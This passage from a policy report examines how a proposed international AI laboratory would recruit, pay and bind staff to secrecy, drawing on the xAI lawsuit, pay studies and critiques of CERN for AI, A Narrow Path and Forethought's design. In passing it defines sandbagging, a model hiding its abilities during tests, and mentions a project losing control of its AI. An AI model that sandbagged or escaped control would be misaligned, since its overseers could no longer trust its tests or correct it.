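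The length of the delay can be based on how fast the field is advancing. If better methods keep tripling effective computing power each year, outsiders would need about eight months to match a secret method that halves the computing power needed for a given result. Some advantage would remain after that, because a departing researcher's new employer could still combine the method with its own improvements.

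If 100 researchers earning €500,000 a year left in the same year, eight months of paid leave for each would cost about €33 million, roughly 2 per cent of the yearly staff budget that Juijn and colleagues planned. The leave could also make the researchers' skills less valuable, because the field changes so quickly.

A duty of secrecy should continue after the leave ends, backed by the civil and criminal penalties already described. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not realise which parts of their knowledge are secret. At the exit interview, the laboratory should therefore list the protected methods by name and give the date when each one's protection expires, so the person knows what they can use in their next job.

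The laboratory should keep its confidentiality agreements narrow. In 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. A laboratory that made deferred bonuses depend on secrecy could be tempted to do something similar. Any such bonus condition should cover only methods and model weights, leaving staff free to criticise management or report a danger.

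### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

A dispute between two American companies shows how little a former employer may be able to do once a researcher has an offer from a rival. Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to its whole range of technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. He accepted a job at OpenAI in July 2025, and xAI sued him that August, alleging that he had uploaded confidential files to personal storage three days before he resigned. He had also just sold about $7 million of his shares, and xAI says he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes the complaint.

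The court acted quickly against Li himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

xAI had much less success against OpenAI, which it sued separately that September. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She found that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI tried again with a revised complaint, and on 15 June she dismissed that one for good. She held that asking a new recruit to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg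 Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her ruling did not settle xAI's claims against Li.

The lawyer Sarah Tishler explained that downloaded files alone were not enough, because xAI also had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets (Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*). A shared laboratory would find this at least as hard to show, especially if the researcher took no files and the new employer was in a country outside the treaty. Limiting what any one engineer could see would protect the laboratory better than litigation. Such limits would have been difficult at xAI in 2024, when about 20 engineers were building everything, but a laboratory of 3,000 would not have that difficulty.

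### What the rules cost in recruitment

These rules all make the job worse for someone who wants to publish, travel to conferences and change employers freely. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion about an extreme case. Nevo replied in the same article that the strictest rules for weights would affect only small groups, but rules for insights would affect more people, because many more know the methods.

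The best estimate of what the right to publish is worth to researchers comes from biology, where the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same scientists and found in 2004 that employers who let them publish paid roughly 25 per cent less. By that measure, a job at €500,000 with the right to publish would be about as attractive as one at €667,000 without it. Paying the difference to 1,000 researchers would cost about €500 million over three years, less than 2 per cent of the planned budget for CERN for AI.

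Stern's sample was small, and AI researchers may value publishing differently. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering and found that the students differed widely in how much pay they would give up to publish. The premium also depends on where a recruit comes from. A professor would give up much more freedom to publish than someone at OpenAI, who already works under secrecy rules.

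Non-compete clauses may drive away the people a laboratory most wants. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then became more likely to move to states that did not enforce them, especially inventors with the most influential patents. Most of these inventors were not AI researchers, but AI researchers have at least as many other places to work. Paid leave is a safer choice because a candidate can see in advance how long it lasts and how much it pays.

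Higher pay cannot fully replace recognition. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. Academics in the United States found them independently within a few years and became famous. GCHQ did not let its scientists take credit until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. An AI laboratory could date and seal a record of each discovery, then publish it with the discoverers' names once the secrecy period ended.

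Combining limited terms with an open tier could make up for more of these losses. A researcher might spend three years training the largest models in the closed part of the laboratory, then a year in the open part, studying older models and publishing the results. Their secret knowledge would lose value during that year just as it would during paid leave, but they would be doing useful work and rebuilding a public record before they looked for another job. However, they would also be working alongside outside academics while the laboratory's recent methods were still fresh in their memory. Reviewers would need to check their papers closely, and some insights would probably still get out in casual conversation.

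## How the proposals have been evaluated

Secrecy rules, security checks and pay all affect whether researchers would join, but nobody appears to have tested a proposal on the people it would need to hire, so the published evaluations don't show how many engineers would leave a company such as Anthropic for a shared laboratory. Some evaluations are arguments by individual experts, who can show that a plan rests on a weak assumption. Others are criticism written by volunteers during a short organised event, which can identify gaps in a plan's text. There is also a comparison of a shared laboratory with other ways to govern AI, which can show what governments give up by choosing the laboratory.

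A survey could give a rough estimate of how much the proposed working conditions would deter researchers. Researchers would choose between pairs of invented job offers that differed in pay, the right to publish, security checks and who ran the laboratory. If losing the right to publish put them off as much as a €200,000 pay cut, the laboratory would know roughly how much extra pay would offset that rule. People don't always do what they say they would in surveys, but even a few hundred answers would be better than the guesses the proposals now rely on.

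### The June 2025 sprint on A Narrow Path

In June 2025 the campaign group ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to find faults in *A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI had published. Participants submitted short projects, and reviewers commented on them.

*Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson, 2025) reviews all six policies in the plan's first phase, which include bans on certain kinds of AI and licences for large models. The entry is dated 14 June, the day after the sprint began, so there was time to find gaps in the plan's text but not to gather new evidence. GUARD, the plan's shared laboratory, appears only in the next phase, so the entry covers the bans that would give the laboratory its monopoly but contains little about the laboratory itself.

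Giftson found some definitions vague and the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. Giftson also thought that the licensing rules seemed unfair, that the plan made no provision for rare, extreme events, and that states needed more incentives to sign the treaty. The reviewer called Giftson's analysis thoughtful and highlighted its points about the lack of incentives and about sandbagging, in which a model or its developer hides the model's abilities during a test.

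States' incentives to join matter most for staffing, because researchers can continue the banned work in any state that stays out. Giftson's remedies don't really address these incentives. They include oversight that starts with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Both would require more of states without offering them more in return, and the moratorium would put more researchers out of work. Giftson concedes that even these changes would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

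Another participant suggested that local officials in China might protect an AI company that brought their region growth and prestige, as officials in Hebei and Shandong once under-reported air pollution to protect local factories. The national government would also have less reason to comply once China could make its own advanced chips. In either case, Chinese researchers could keep their frontier jobs despite the treaty.

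The same participant suggested offering China incentives from the start, including access to chips and high-status roles in GUARD. Promising roles might help persuade a government, but it would make laboratory posts part of a diplomatic bargain. The director would then find it harder to turn down a weak candidate from a country whose signature the treaty needed.

### Forethought's comparison with three alternatives

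Forethought compares an international AGI project with a project run by the US government alone, private development under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. The comparison covers only international projects that involve a coalition of democracies including the United States. The table summarises its main points.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
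|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits formally; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucratic; more actors, which could make security harder |
| Regulated private companies | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing; government involvement could improve security | More centralised, so power is easier to abuse; perhaps less innovation |
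| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

By these judgements, the international project would probably be the second most secure of the three realistic options, protecting its secrets better than private companies do but worse than the US government could alone. Forethought presents these differences as possibilities and does not estimate their size.

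Forethought worries that bureaucracy could make an international project slow enough to fall behind its competitors or incompetent enough to lose control of its own AI. It still tentatively prefers the international project, but has remaining doubts about bureaucracy and poor decisions, how unusual the arrangement would be, and whether it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. The author does not plan to continue this line of research, so the comparison may remain unfinished.

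Forethought separately gives recruitment as a reason for the United States to join. It expects that people in other countries might hesitate to help build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant, and that an international project would give the United States access to these people. It makes a similar claim about Americans who dislike working for their government. A survey like the one above could test both claims by describing the same job under different sponsors.

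CERN for AI and the bridge powers' partnership compare less favourably with private companies, because most of the advantages over them come from a monopoly, which neither project would have. Both would still have to satisfy many governments, and secrets could leak from many places.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, accepts that a joint project could become a large and ineffective bureaucracy. To reduce the risk, he would leave companies to do whatever they do better, such as making chips, and avoid voting rules that let the least willing member hold everyone back. EuroHPC's unfilled posts suggest that the founders would also have to simplify hiring.

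Forethought's own design follows similar principles by contracting development out to companies and giving the United States a majority of votes. But a US majority weakens the limits on American power, which were the main reason to prefer an international project to an American one. The draft treaty does not list hiring, vetting or secrecy rules as major decisions, so the United States could set them alone and decide who gets access to the most sensitive work.

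Brundage also asks how governments could close the project gracefully if it failed, but leaves the question open. This is a serious question for secrecy because closing the laboratory would put its whole staff on the job market at once, with everything they knew, and leave nobody obviously responsible for guarding the weights or paying the deferred bonuses.

### The lack of a detailed plan

Brundage, who supports a CERN for AI, wrote in late 2024 that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan. Such a plan would have to answer doubts about feasibility and give companies and countries reasons to take part. He thought people would naturally be sceptical of such a large change without one.

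In his own version, members would first build chips and data centres that met RAND's highest level of protection for model weights, then work out how to make very capable AI safe, and only then combine their resources to build it. They could join gradually. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent. Commitments could also take effect only once enough others had signed, so that nobody took the risk alone. This is a reasonable way to pool chips, which a company can commit a few at a time. It would work less well for researchers, because a company that lends even a few of its best people may reveal much of what it knows.

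Brundage does not say what the staff would earn or how the project would choose them, and he leaves the commercial arrangements for the reader to work out. The table below shows how fully his sketch and three other designs cover the details that a recruit or a finance ministry would want. "Specified" means that the text gives a checkable figure, rule or standard. "Mentioned" means that the text raises the matter without giving one.

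| Design | Pay level | Hiring rules | Duties on states | Law against leaks | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Absent | Mentioned: selection criteria and non-compete clauses | Specified for the ban, absent for recruitment | Mentioned: threat of prison | Mentioned: strict measures, but no defined attacker |
| CERN for AI, by Juijn and colleagues | Specified: average cost of €500,000 a year | Mentioned: leaders come first, legal form left open | Mentioned: governments must secure their systems to receive sensitive results | Absent from its security plan | Specified: SL1 to SL4, depending on the work |
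| Brundage's CERN for AI | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: conditional commitments and rules for secure chips | Absent | Specified: SL5 for the weights |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Absent | Absent | Specified for the ban, absent for recruitment | Absent | Specified: no theft even by state-level cyberattack |

The table leaves out GUARD and CIGI's laboratory, which are parts of much wider treaty plans. The US-China and bridge powers' plans for other competing laboratories give no figure for pay.

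Even specific proposals can be inadequate or impractical. The €500,000 in the CERN for AI plan is now well under half of what Anthropic spends on its average employee. Forethought's security standard exceeds even RAND's SL5 and may be unattainable.

More detail may not be enough to persuade governments. Pataki, Reddel and Juijn urged the new European Commissioners to draw up an action plan quickly, warning that the following months could determine whether a CERN for AI succeeded. The Centre for Future Generations published its fuller design in January 2025, supported by the Good Lobby's legal analysis. Almost two years later, no government has committed to building it. The plan may still have offered governments too little, or they may have preferred to support their own companies. Brundage himself says that countries such as the United States and China have little or no trust in each other,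 which a better-drafted plan would not change.

### What the comparison with CERN supports

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, concludes from CERN's history that copying CERN for AI is unlikely to work, although the name "CERN for AI" suggests that governments have already solved a similar problem. Frazier is discussing an institution that studies the risks of AI, but his points about staff and secrecy also apply to a laboratory that builds AI.

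CERN got many of its early staff because several member states shut down their national physics laboratories and sent the people and money to Geneva. Frazier doubts that governments would do the same for AI, because they see AI as a source of national power. For example, South Korea wanted to be one of the top three AI countries by 2027, and France had promised €500 million to create national "champions".

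Proposals for exclusive laboratories address this objection by requiring rival laboratories to close. CERN's members gave up rival laboratories by choice, and MAGIC's members would do so under a treaty. A laboratory that competes with others cannot rely on such closures, and the problem is worse for AI than Frazier describes, because most of the people who can train a frontier model would still work for private companies even if governments transferred every researcher they employ.

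CERN's founders also had little reason to hide results from each other, because its convention limits it to fundamental science and rules out military work. AI research, by contrast, has both military and commercial uses. Forethought's list of founders includes the United States and Japan. Frazier points out that US law bars Japanese citizens from contributing to sensitive research that the US government sponsors, although Japan is a close ally. Japan would also have to change its own laws before the two countries could easily exchange such secrets.

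Frazier is too generous in praising CERN's members for contributing without a guaranteed return for their own economies, because several of them have since linked their support to getting a larger share of its jobs. An AI laboratory should expect this pressure from the beginning, since its members would be paying far more.

Frazier also gives a good reason to make a laboratory international. Experts may hesitate to join another country's national project, or the law may stop them, and some citizens will avoid work that could serve their own government's military aims. This supports Forethought's claim about recruitment, though neither offers a survey of researchers. The advantage would shrink if an international laboratory worked for its members' armies.

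As an alternative, Frazier recommends a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists meet periodically to summarise research findings. This would avoid most of the staffing and secrecy problems, because the experts could keep their jobs and the panel would have no model weights to guard. But it would not give Europe its own model or end a race between companies, so it is a substitute only for governments that mainly want advice.

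An essay in Chatham House's *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024) also concentrates on safety research. It predicts that a public institute would probably not control the most capable models and would depend on companies for information about them. Some researchers would find it less attractive to work so far behind the companies, so the institute would need incentives that could compete with industry's. Giving the institute copies of the companies' models would help, but could also make those models less secure.

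A laboratory that built its own frontier models would not depend on other developers for access, though one that aimed to compete with them would still start behind. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that early access to other developers' models can also attract good staff, at least to an institution of about a hundred people. Chatham House adds that some research into how models work internally may not need the newest models, so it would suit the open part of CERN for AI.

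The essay also raises the possibility that safety researchers do their best work inside companies, where they can see risks as they develop. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already questioned whether diverting them from frontier laboratories was worthwhile. Brundage takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the best safety engineer now helps only one company, which may not have the most capable model, whereas in a joint project that person's work could protect everyone's models.

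The effect of hiring safety researchers away from companies depends on whether the laboratory shares what it learns. If it publishes a method that makes models safer, every company can use it, and the researcher has done more good than by staying at one of them. If it keeps the method secret because the method would also make models more capable, the companies have lost a safety researcher and gained nothing. An exclusive laboratory would avoid this choice within its member states, since no company there would still be building frontier models.

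CERN is also a doubtful guide to how long construction would take. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build its largest collider over a decade. Chatham House notes that an AI laboratory could add chips in stages and grow much faster. The laboratory could therefore have working hardware long before it had a full staff, whereas CERN's physicists had years to prepare for the collider.

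### Whether an exclusive laboratory would be safer than companies

An exclusive laboratory would hire many of the companies' researchers and use similar methods to build the same technology, and Forethought's project might employ one of the companies, so it is unclear why the result would be less dangerous. It could be more dangerous, because a single break-in or bad leader would affect the most capable AI in the world. Brundage warns that a poorly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse.

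The best reply is that a laboratory without close rivals can pause much more easily than a company with competitors close behind. Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is improving very quickly. Brundage also wants the project to have a clear lead so that it can take its time over safety.

How long the laboratory could pause before outsiders caught up depends on how well it keeps its secrets. If it had ten times the computing power of the nearest outside project, and its methods got three times as much out of each chip, its total lead would be thirtyfold. If it then stopped, and outsiders tripled the efficiency of their methods every year without adding chips, they would catch up in about 3.1 years (3^3.1 ≈ 30). If all its methods had leaked beforehand, the lead would be tenfold and would last about 2.1 years. If a thief copied the weights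 of its best model, outsiders with enough chips to run it would have the same model at once.

Brundage suggests dividing the methods among groups of staff so that nobody knows them all, which would limit the damage from a leak. He also expects the project to absorb ideas from around the world while letting few out, leaving its rivals with a smaller pool of talent. Forethought expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to secure. Neither estimates how much of the lead would survive a serious attempt at espionage, and a laboratory with the world's only frontier models would attract many such attempts.

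A long lead would also give more power to whoever controlled the laboratory. Besides the two-thirds vote on deployment, Forethought's draft treaty would require that models not be loyal to any single country or person. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement to follow within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Brundage would require wider agreement for more dangerous decisions, and perhaps leave some of them to people chosen at random.

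He also relies on the staff as a check. If the leadership made a false claim about who could use the models or change their behaviour, employees who knew better should be able to disprove it quickly. Dividing up the secrets makes this harder, because an engineer who sees only one part of the project cannot tell whether a claim about another part is true. Brundage recognises that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He says it might then have to rely on its advantage in computing power instead, which in the example above would mean accepting a lead of about two years rather than three if the methods leaked. Inspectors with access to every group could check the leadership's claims while keeping the secrets divided among staff, but they would know more of those secrets than almost anyone who worked at the laboratory.
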